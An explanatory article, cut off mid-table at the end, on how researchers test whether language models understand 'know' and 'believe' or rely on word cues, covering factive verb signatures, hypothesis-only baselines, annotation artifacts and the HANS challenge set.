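# How evaluations tell whether a language model reasons about belief and knowledge or follows word cues

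## Belief, knowledge, truth and the verbs that report them

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce an answer word by word. Researchers test these models on short passages about what people know or believe, each followed by a question about the person or the facts. Users often tell language models what they think, and some of it is false, so a model that handles medical notes or witness statements has to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Many of the test questions contain a single word that gives the answer away, and much of the research examines whether a model relied on the passage or on that word.

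Two items show the problem:

- Ann knows that the bridge is closed. Is it closed?
- Ann believes that the bridge is closed. Is it closed?

The right answers are "yes" and "the sentence does not settle it". A reader can reach them by understanding that people can know only what is true but can believe what is false. A two-line program can also reach them by printing "yes" if the passage contains "knows" and "cannot tell" if it contains "believes". The program does not use Ann, the bridge or the question, yet it scores perfectly. The reader and the program would still get the same score on a thousand more pairs with the same pattern.

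"Know" and "believe" are attitude verbs, which report someone's stance towards a claim. The embedded claim is the claim that follows the verb, such as "the bridge is closed" in "Ana believes the bridge is closed". The gold answer to a test question is the answer scored as correct.

### Why knowledge requires truth

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, agree that nobody can know something false. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the number eighty-four. It is not prime, so nobody knows that it is prime, however sure they feel. Someone could still believe that it is prime, because beliefs can be false.

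A belief can be true without being knowledge. If someone flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, they have made a lucky guess. The traditional analysis therefore adds a third condition, justification, so that a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they have adequate grounds for it. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that these three conditions are not enough. In an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water and then happen to find real water under a rock at the same spot. Their belief that there was water there was true, and they had some reason for it, but they did not know it.

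If a test item says "Ann knows that the bridge is closed", a reader can conclude that the bridge is closed and, according to all but a few philosophers, that Ann believes it is. But if the item says only that Ann believes the bridge is closed and that it is closed, the reader can't conclude that she knows it.

People also use "know" loosely. After the home team comes back to win, a spectator may say that everyone "knew" it would lose. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such cases that the English verb "knows" does not require truth. Most epistemologists treat these uses as exaggeration, and even Hazlett accepts that the state of knowledge requires truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. A gold answer that treats the clause after "knows" as true is therefore safe for literal sentences but less safe for loose uses like the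 spectator's.

### Factive verbs and verb signatures

Linguists similarly distinguish factive from non-factive verbs. A speaker who uses a factive verb, such as "know" or "realize", takes the embedded claim to be true, even when negating the verb. "Believe" and "think" are non-factive. Veridicality is the wider notion of whether a sentence lets a reader infer that the embedded claim is true. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, contrast "He does not know that the answer is 5" with "He does not think that the answer is 5". A speaker can hardly say the first without taking the answer to be 5, but can say the second whether or not they take the answer to be 5.

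A verb signature is a two-part code for what a sentence implies about the claim embedded under its verb. The first sign gives the implication when the verb is affirmed, and the second gives it when the verb is negated. A + means the claim is true, a − means it is false, and an o means neither follows. The code grew out of work by the linguist Lauri Karttunen. In *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen (2006) compiled a table of these implications for a few hundred English verbs.

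| Construction | Signature | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| know that | +/+ | Ann knew that the bridge was closed: it was | Ann did not know that the bridge was closed: it was |
| manage to | +/− | Ann managed to cross: she crossed | Ann did not manage to cross: she did not cross |
| forget to | −/+ | Ann forgot to call: she did not call | Ann did not forget to call: she called |
| refuse to | −/o | Ann refused to pay: she did not pay | Ann did not refuse to pay: open |
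| attempt to | o/− | Ann attempted to cross: open | Ann did not attempt to cross: she did not cross |
| think that | o/o | Ann thought that the bridge was closed: open | Ann did not think that the bridge was closed: open |

A verb's signature depends on the construction it appears in. "Ed forgot that the door was closed" and its negation both imply that the door was closed, so "forget that" is +/+, whereas "forget to" is −/+. A rule that assigns a single signature to the word "forget" therefore can't be right for both. "Know" also varies by construction. Unlike "know that", "Ann knows whether the bridge is closed" doesn't imply either that the bridge is closed or that it isn't.

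Some entries are more certain than others. Most readers told that someone did not refuse to take part will assume that he took part, but Nairn and colleagues point out that the speaker could add that he was not even eligible. They therefore enter "refuse to" as implying nothing under negation. Ross and Pavlick assigned every verb missing from their dictionary of implications to the o/o class by default, and "prove that" ended up there, although nobody can prove what is false. "Think" is not quite neutral in use either. Some linguists hold that "John thinks the door is locked" weakly suggests that it isn't. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which compared 41 language models with human readers, reports that both leaned towards attributing a mistaken belief when a passage used verbs like "think". Ordinary readers also depart from the signatures in other ways, often by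 taking a claim as true where the signature has an o.

### Projection, and why one verb is not enough

Signatures cover only affirmative and negative sentences. An implication projects if it survives when a speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it in an if-clause. "Ann doesn't know that the bridge is closed", "Does Ann know that the bridge is closed?" and "If Ann knows that the bridge is closed, she will take the ferry" all imply that the bridge is closed. With "manage to", however, the question "Did Ann manage to cross?" leaves open whether she crossed. *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives* (Karttunen, 2012) describes this as a contrast between presuppositions, which a speaker takes for granted and which persist in all three settings, and entailments, which do not.

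Projection is a tendency that context can block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) compares two real sentences. An American general told a reporter in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and added that he didn't know if the Taliban leader was dead either. A fan of *Star Wars* wrote that "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive". Both sentences negate "know", but only the one about Vader implies the embedded claim. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of presupposition explains the difference. If it were common ground that Mullah Omar was alive, the general would know it and his sentence would be false, so a listener concludes that he isn't taking it for granted. This reasoning doesn't apply to the sentence about Vader, so a listener can still assume that Luke was alive.

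Other factive verbs commit the speaker to the truth of what follows even less consistently. Karttunen observed decades ago that "If I realize later that I have not told the truth" does not commit the speaker to having said something untrue. Tonhauser and Degen (2020) report in *Which predicates are factive?* that researchers don't agree on which properties define a factive verb or which verbs have them. Anyone who builds a test from a list of factives is therefore taking a position on these questions, perhaps without noticing.

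Verbs also stack, and then the outer ones decide how to read the inner ones. Nairn and colleagues worked out a procedure for this. In simplified form, start at the top of the sentence with the value +. At each verb, going inwards, take the first sign of its signature if the current value is +, take the second if it is −, and stay at o once the value is o. The word "not" counts as −/+. Take their example "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave", where "force to" is +/o:

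1. "Not" turns + into −.
2. "Forget to", under −, gives +.
3. "Force to", under +, gives +, so Dave left.

Without the "not", "forget to" implies that the forcing did not happen (−), and "force to" under − leaves open whether the forced action happened (o). Deleting the "not" therefore changes the answer from "yes" to "cannot tell", whereas a rule that flips the answer for every "not" would wrongly give "no".

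"John believes that Ed managed to leave" implies nothing about whether Ed left, because "believe" sets the value to o. The same procedure can also start inside John's beliefs, where it gives +, meaning that John believes Ed left. A sentence can therefore have one answer for what is true and another for what is true according to John, and a question has to make clear which of them it is about.

### Natural language inference

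Many tests of these inferences use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the hypothesis is "The bridge is closed", the premise "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" is labeled entailment, and "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" is labeled neutral. The premise "Ann refused to pay" contradicts the hypothesis "Ann paid". The neutral label matters here because without it, a model can get full marks for treating everything anyone believes as false. PASCAL, an early NLI competition, allowed this by merging "false" and "unknown" into one answer.

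Datasets differ on what counts as implying. By the textbook definition, the truth of the premise must guarantee the truth of the hypothesis. Many datasets instead record what people ordinarily infer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this practice "entailment by democracy", which is reasonable for studying how people use language but can't establish that an inference is correct. Ross and Pavlick describe a related split between a sentence-meaning view, which includes only what the words imply in any context, and a speaker-meaning view, which also includes what a listener would naturally take from them. On the speaker-meaning view, "He did not refuse to speak" implies that he spoke, while the sentence-meaning view leaves this open. A model can therefore lose a mark on one dataset for an answer that another would reward.

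### A legitimate cue and a possible shortcut

Epistemic competence is the ability to use the meaning of a whole passage to answer questions about what is true and who believes or knows what, and to answer consistently when the wording changes but the right answer does not. A shortcut is any rule that scores well on a test set without the ability the test is meant to measure. A lexical heuristic is a shortcut that bases the answer on the presence of a word and ignores the rest of the passage.

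A model that follows the heuristic "knows, therefore yes" will answer "yes" to every passage containing "knows". A competent model will change its answer when the context changes the correct answer, and will keep its answer when "is well aware that" replaces "knows that". A challenge set is a collection of items chosen so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

If someone knows something, it is true, but people can believe things that are false. Someone who ignored the verb would have to answer the two bridge items alike and would get one of them wrong. Sensitivity to the verb is part of competence, so a model's answer should change when an experimenter swaps "knows" for "believes", and the change is not evidence of a shortcut.

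Evaluations need to test whether the model uses the verb together with everything else that bears on the answer, including negation, the speaker, the context and the question. "I don't know that the bridge is closed" leaves open whether the bridge is closed. If Ben has misread a sign and says he knows that the bridge is closed, his claim is poor evidence that it is. If the passage is "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" and the question is whether Ben believes it, the verb doesn't help answer the question. A model that answers "yes" whenever "know" appears would answer "yes" in all three cases.

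Conversely, people can infer whether a claim is true even when the verb is non-factive. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2021) discusses a sentence about a woman who "could hardly believe that she had a daughter" old enough for university. By its signature, "believe" implies neither that the claim after it is true nor that it is false, but people rated this claim 2.38 on a scale from −3 (false) to 3 (true), since the idiom expresses amazement at a fact. The paper's title is a similar example, because most people who hear it conclude that he does not know better than the doctors.

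Some procedures also fall between the crude heuristic and full competence. The procedure of Nairn and colleagues handles negation and stacked verbs, so it is not a lexical heuristic, but it would still fail on the example of the amazed mother. A model might have learned something similarly intermediate, such as a rule for "know" plus a few rules about "not". Passing an item that the word rule gets wrong rules out that rule, but the model may still depend on a slightly longer one that the item does not test.

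### Three things a question can be about

A test may be after a model's tracking of another person's belief, its inference from a report to the truth, or its own judgement of what is true. They are easy to run together, because the questions look so alike. A false claim that everyone recognises pulls them apart:

| Question | "Ann believes that London is the capital of France" | "Ann knows that London is the capital of France" |
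|---|---|---|
| Does Ann believe it? | yes | yes, going by the report |
| Does the sentence imply it? | no | yes |
| Is it true? | no | no, so the report is false |

The two "no" answers under "believes" have different reasons. The sentence does not imply the claim because beliefs can be mistaken, and the claim is false because the capital is Paris. A model that answers "no" to the last question after "knows" is correctly rejecting the report, not misunderstanding the verb.

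Tracking a belief means reporting what someone holds, whether or not it is true. A false-belief task tests this with a story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question about what the character thinks. A confirmation question asks whether someone holds a belief just stated. The question set KaBLE, which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*, includes items of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", but models miss it more often when X is false. The factual-false gap is accuracy on items with true embedded claims minus accuracy on items with false ones. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found an average gap of 28 percentage points with "believe" across ten models. They attribute it to task confusion, in which a model answers whether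 a claim is true instead of whether someone believes it. If they are right, the wrong answers don't show that the model takes belief to require truth.

A verification question concerns whether the embedded claim is true, and what it measures depends on the claim. A model's training gives it no information about whether Ann's bridge is closed, so the answer has to come from the report. If the claim is about the capital of France, the model can answer from memory without using the report.

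Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) use that second situation in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and worded every falsehood in 19 ways, from flat assertion to "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They counted a model as accepting the falsehood only if it then both denied the real fact and affirmed the false one. Across 18 models, belief reports were among the least persuasive wordings. A model that understands that brothers can be wrong would be expected to respond this way, but a model that relied on its memory would also stick with Paris, so a single answer cannot separate the two. However, memory alone cannot explain why a model accepts a falsehood in one wording and rejects it in another, because the fact stays the same. Du and colleagues do not treat either accepting or rejecting the falsehood as correct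 in general, because an assistant should sometimes take a user's word and sometimes keep to what it has learned.

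## Tests that hide part of the input

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so the hypothesis "The bridge is closed" has no label without a premise. If a program can still guess a dataset's labels from the hypotheses alone, the wording of the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels. Researchers check for this with a partial-input baseline. They delete the same part of every training and test item, train a new model on what remains and score it. If only the hypothesis remains, this is called a hypothesis-only baseline. Researchers compare the model's score with what a program would get by always giving the most common label, which is about 33% when three labels are equally frequent.

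### How crowd workers gave the labels away

The best-known results date from 2018, when the leading NLI systems were classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of labeled pairs and tested on other pairs from the same collection. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) had about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each, one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI repeated the procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

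In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

They called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts and traced them to the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. To write something that had to be true, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might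 be true, they added a detail or a motive, which made "tall", "favorite" and "because" signs of the neutral label. Neutral hypotheses were also longer.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" later turned up among the strongest signs of entailment.

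Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten datasets using only the hypotheses, without the premises. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, and on SNLI it reached 69.0% accuracy. In one of the six, the hypotheses came from templates rather than crowd workers, for example "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The network scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for a system that also used the premises. On the hypotheses about awareness it was right 88.7% of the time, against 59.9% for always guessing the most common label.

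Poliak and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to background knowledge about the subject of the sentence. The network correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and rejected the same claim about a "campaign", but neither answer requires the premise. A test of who is aware of what will have the same flaw if its subjects include both people and things without minds.

### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

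Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of the label's share among items with the word, divided by its share among all items. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. If a third of all items are contradictions, the ratio is 0.88/0.33, or about 2.6, and the PMI is about 1.4 in base 2.

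PMI can overrate rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which moves the scores of rare words towards zero.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for SNLI. Because they tested about 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. The first two rows below use Poliak and colleagues' counts, and the last two are invented.

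| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | 95 | 1.40 | 0.52 | 12.0 |
| Nobody | 52 | 52 | 1.58 | 0.37 | 10.2 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| a common word with a slight lean | 10,000 | 3,700 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 7.8 |

The last row shows the kind of word that a PMI ranking misses. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment was "there". Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained classifier single words as inputs. Its confidence in a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They note that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the classifier may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

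### Should "know" predict the answer?

Gardner and colleagues built this test to support a stronger claim, that language understanding tasks should be competency problems. In a competency problem, no single feature, such as the presence of one word, makes any label more likely than another. In film reviews "amazing" usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In their view, a model that has learned this correlation has learned about reviewers' habits, and a test of understanding should remove the correlation.

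They also show why larger datasets don't solve the problem. Suppose half the examples containing "amazing" would be positive, but writers discard each negative one with probability r. The positive share of the examples they keep is then 1/(2 − r), or two-thirds if they discard half the negative ones. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change that share and only makes the skew easier to detect.

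A test builder can remove some of the word cues associated with "know". The premise "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" entails "The bridge is closed", contradicts "The bridge is open" and is neutral towards "Ben believes that the bridge is closed". If the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair, "knows" alone no longer predicts the label. But "knows" together with a hypothesis that repeats the embedded claim still predicts entailment. The builder can break that pattern by adding the premise "Ben says that Ann knows that the bridge is closed", which doesn't establish whether the bridge is closed. A rule that also checks for "says" will still predict the label, though.

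Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that, in general, balancing single words leaves pairs of words that predict the label, and balancing pairs leaves longer combinations. If a builder balanced every combination, a model would have nothing left to learn, because the meaning of the sentences would no longer predict the label either.

A more basic objection is that "know" predicts the answer because of its meaning, not because of writers' habits. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes how necessary a feature is from how sufficient it is. A feature is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label in any context. A director's name in a film review is neither. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so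 a model should take it into account but shouldn't base its answer on that word alone. "Know" is similar, since replacing it can change the answer but its presence alone doesn't determine it.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) adds that words will correlate with labels in almost any realistic dataset, even without biased writers, so a statistical test can't show which correlations are harmful. Someone who knows the language and the task has to decide that. For example, a high z for "knows" may only reflect what the verb means, even though a high z for "sleeping" reveals a flaw in the data. Gardner and colleagues' demand is therefore reasonable advice for composing a test, but too strict a standard for what a model may use.

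### Whether models use the leak

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the whole item may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the SNLI test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). Three leading systems, which saw both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy items and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. The drop fits that conclusion, but a system that used only the classifier's cues would have failed the hard items, and these systems got most of them right.

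Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the question more directly. They mostly chose items that a model could label correctly from part of the input, then rewrote the context (the premise) so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was in a lush green field. In the new one, she was on an ox in the Sahara, so the correct label changed from contradiction to entailment. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction", which was now wrong.

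Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such items, half of them from SNLI. A classifier trained on the ordinary SNLI data, where the label can often be guessed without the premise, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six label changes. It got only 42% right for items that changed from neutral to entailment. The classifier had therefore learned to use the premise, but it still relied on artifacts in some cases. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they are a reason to test the model further.

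### Shortcuts that the baseline misses

A baseline at chance doesn't clear a dataset either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with a dataset that they spoiled on purpose. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the pair gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
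|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a model that sees only one of the sentences can't use the code word to predict the label. But it can get every item right if it sees both sentences, even without understanding English.

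Real data has milder versions of this problem. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that had previously counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a boy is crying and the added noun was "camera". Nobody could infer a contradiction from that, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data.

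Attitude verbs make this kind of miss likely because the verb is usually in the premise. The two bridge items that introduced the problem both ask "Is it closed?", so a model that sees only the question can do no better than chance. Yet the two-line program that looks for "knows" scores perfectly. A test builder has to hide everything except the verb to find that cue.

### Hidden-input checks on language model benchmarks

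Current language models usually answer a benchmark's questions without first training on its items, so they have less opportunity to learn patterns specific to that benchmark. Researchers still test them with part of the input hidden, mostly by removing the question from a multiple-choice item and leaving the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Without training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options. A model can therefore score low when prompted even if the options contain cues it could learn to use through training.

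Training a model on test questions can reveal differences between benchmarks that prompting alone does not. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that a model answering questions about images without seeing them scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of both VSI-Bench and MMStar. Training on the text of other test items added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench, which uses templates, but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose builders had selected items that require the image.

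Having a language model write the items doesn't remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on NLI data written by language models, well above the 2018 figures for human-written data. "There" was one of the giveaway words, possibly because the models copied it from examples in their prompts. Items whose right answer is "cannot tell" need particular care. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes an image benchmark whose builders made the unanswerable questions from standard templates, so the wording alone separated them perfectly from the answerable ones.

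A capable model can also succeed on a partial input through knowledge and reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options, and all scored well above chance. They then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote for school science questions. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. The written reasoning passed the researchers' checks, but it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

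Language models also have knowledge that the 2018 classifiers lacked. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models tend to judge an inference by whether they remember the hypothesis as true. When the embedded claims are familiar facts, a high hypothesis-only score may therefore come from memory rather than the wording of the items.

Some tests of belief have equally simple shortcuts. A program can answer confirmation questions without any of the input if the answer is always "yes". *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) lists rules that answer questions about stories without tracking what any character believes. In the benchmark ExploreToM, 58% of the items ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together,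 the two rules would score about 87%. On an older benchmark, ToMi, two rules reach 75% by giving an object's final location when the question asks where it really is, and the first container when the question asks where it was at the beginning. A high overall score on ToMi can therefore come largely from these two kinds of question, neither of which is about a belief.

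## Challenge sets built from templates

Researchers use hidden-input tests to look for shortcuts in a dataset, and challenge sets to test whether a model follows one. To build a challenge set, they must define the shortcut precisely enough to predict how a model that follows it would answer each item. Many then use templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. One template with a known answer can produce thousands of items.

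### HANS and its three heuristics

The best-known set of this kind is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI models followed one or more of three rules:

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise and hypothesis where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
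| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

The lexical overlap heuristic compares two sentences and ignores what any particular word means, unlike a rule based on a specific word, such as "knows, therefore yes". Such heuristics still matter for attitude verbs, because the claim after "believes that" is a complete clause. A model that followed the constituent heuristic would infer from "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" that the bridge is closed.

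For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in total. Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also overlaps fully with the premise, so they made sure the items for a broader heuristic did not also fit a narrower one.

They also controlled for two other explanations of a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read, so they chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible. A model could also fail an item because its training data lacked the verb in the relevant construction. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might predict that it does if "believe" was always followed by a person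 in its training data. They therefore used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction they needed.

The same training data made the heuristics easy to learn. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training items that supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, so the heuristic is right on 89% of the items it applies to. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. In 133 of the 261 items that contradicted lexical overlap, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those items by adding a rule about negation and keeping the heuristic.

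### How the models scored

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one processed words in sequence, and one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fourth was BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. HANS has only two labels, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment", and chance accuracy is 50%.

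| Model | MultiNLI | Heuristics right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Reads in sequence | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Uses grammar | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that guessed would get about half of each column right. Scores near zero therefore mean the models consistently gave the answer the heuristics predict. The items where the heuristics are right also serve as a check, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score perfectly in the last three columns but fail the column before them.

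BERT's accuracy differed greatly between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on 39% of items like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In sentences with "if" or "unless", it recognised about half the time that the clause after that word need not be true, but never that the other clause need not be true.

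People also found some of the items hard. Three linguists scored 97%, but the 95 crowd workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%. In an earlier experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), while almost all of the models' errors were on the non-entailed ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' results.

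### Training on the templates

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the same templates to the training data, increasing it by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% in all six parts of HANS. So BERT could learn to answer the items correctly, but had not done so from the original training data. However, it could have learned to match thirty sentence patterns to their answers without learning why those answers are right.

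To find out, they repeated the training five times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those six. Some of the learning transferred. BERT scored 84% on unseen items with adverbs like "probably", which do not guarantee the claim that follows, and 96% on those with adverbs like "certainly", which do. But when the training data included passives that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did, BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another. It rejected every valid inference from a passive, though it had accepted all of them before.

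They also tried an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed items from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. The gain may have been smaller on long items because most HANS sentences are short.

### What the verb templates can reveal

Two of the HANS templates use a verb followed by a clause. In the first, the verb guarantees that the clause is true, as in "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" or "The president remembered that the actors performed". The second uses verbs that don't guarantee this, like "said", "believed", "thought" and "assumed". BERT scored 99% on the first template and 22% on the second.

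Such a pair of scores can be combined in two ways. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, a 2022 paper on lexical overlap, subtracts accuracy on the items that contradict a heuristic from accuracy on those that fit it. Here that difference measures how strongly a model leans towards "entailment". Adding the two accuracies, in percent, and subtracting 100 measures how well the model tells the two kinds of item apart, because the result is how often it answers "entailment" when it should minus how often it does so when it shouldn't.

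| | "knew", "remembered" | "said", "believed" | Lean | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent heuristic | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| List of verbs with answers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| BERT, MultiNLI only | 99% | 22% | 77 | 21 |
| BERT, plus other HANS templates | 43% | 98% | −55 | 41 |

The last row comes from the experiment in which McCoy and colleagues left out both verb templates. The extra training made BERT somewhat better at separating the two groups of verbs, but its main effect was to switch BERT from accepting most of the clauses after these verbs to rejecting most of them. BERT now rejected most of what people "remembered" as well as what they "said", so the rise from 22% to 98% on the "said" items doesn't show that it had learned that people can say false things. Even the separation may not come entirely from the verbs, because in the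 sample templates the clause after "said" has an object ("the lawyer saw the banker") and the clause after "remembered" does not.

The table also shows the limits of these two templates. A program that uses only a list of verbs gets every item right, because HANS was designed to detect rules about sentence structure, and "knew, therefore yes" is a rule about a word. The program even gets the item about the doctor who "believed the lawyer saw the officer" right. The correct answer is "non-entailment", because believing something about a lawyer is different from believing the lawyer, but the program gives that answer whenever it finds "believed". BERT scored 2% on that template, so it did not generally follow this rule about "believed". To detect a model that does rely on the verb, a test needs items where "knew" appears and the hypothesis still doesn't follow.

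### Chaining one inference to another

Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) built such items for *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*. They combined two inferences, one from "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" to "A boy was playing a guitar", and another from there to "A kid was playing a guitar". A model that has learned both should be able to infer the last sentence directly from the first. The combined inference is valid only if both steps are, so it fails if "hoped" replaces "realized" or if the last sentence is about a girl.

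They used fifteen verbs that guarantee that the embedded claim is true, such as "know", "notice" and "discover", and fifteen that do not, such as "believe", "hope" and "claim". They trained BERT on the single steps and tested it on the chains. The table shows the results for everyday sentences and crowd workers' results on a sample of 960 items.

| Verb guarantees the embedded claim | Hypothesis follows from that claim | Right answer | Verb rule alone | BERT | People |
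|---|---|---|---|---|---|
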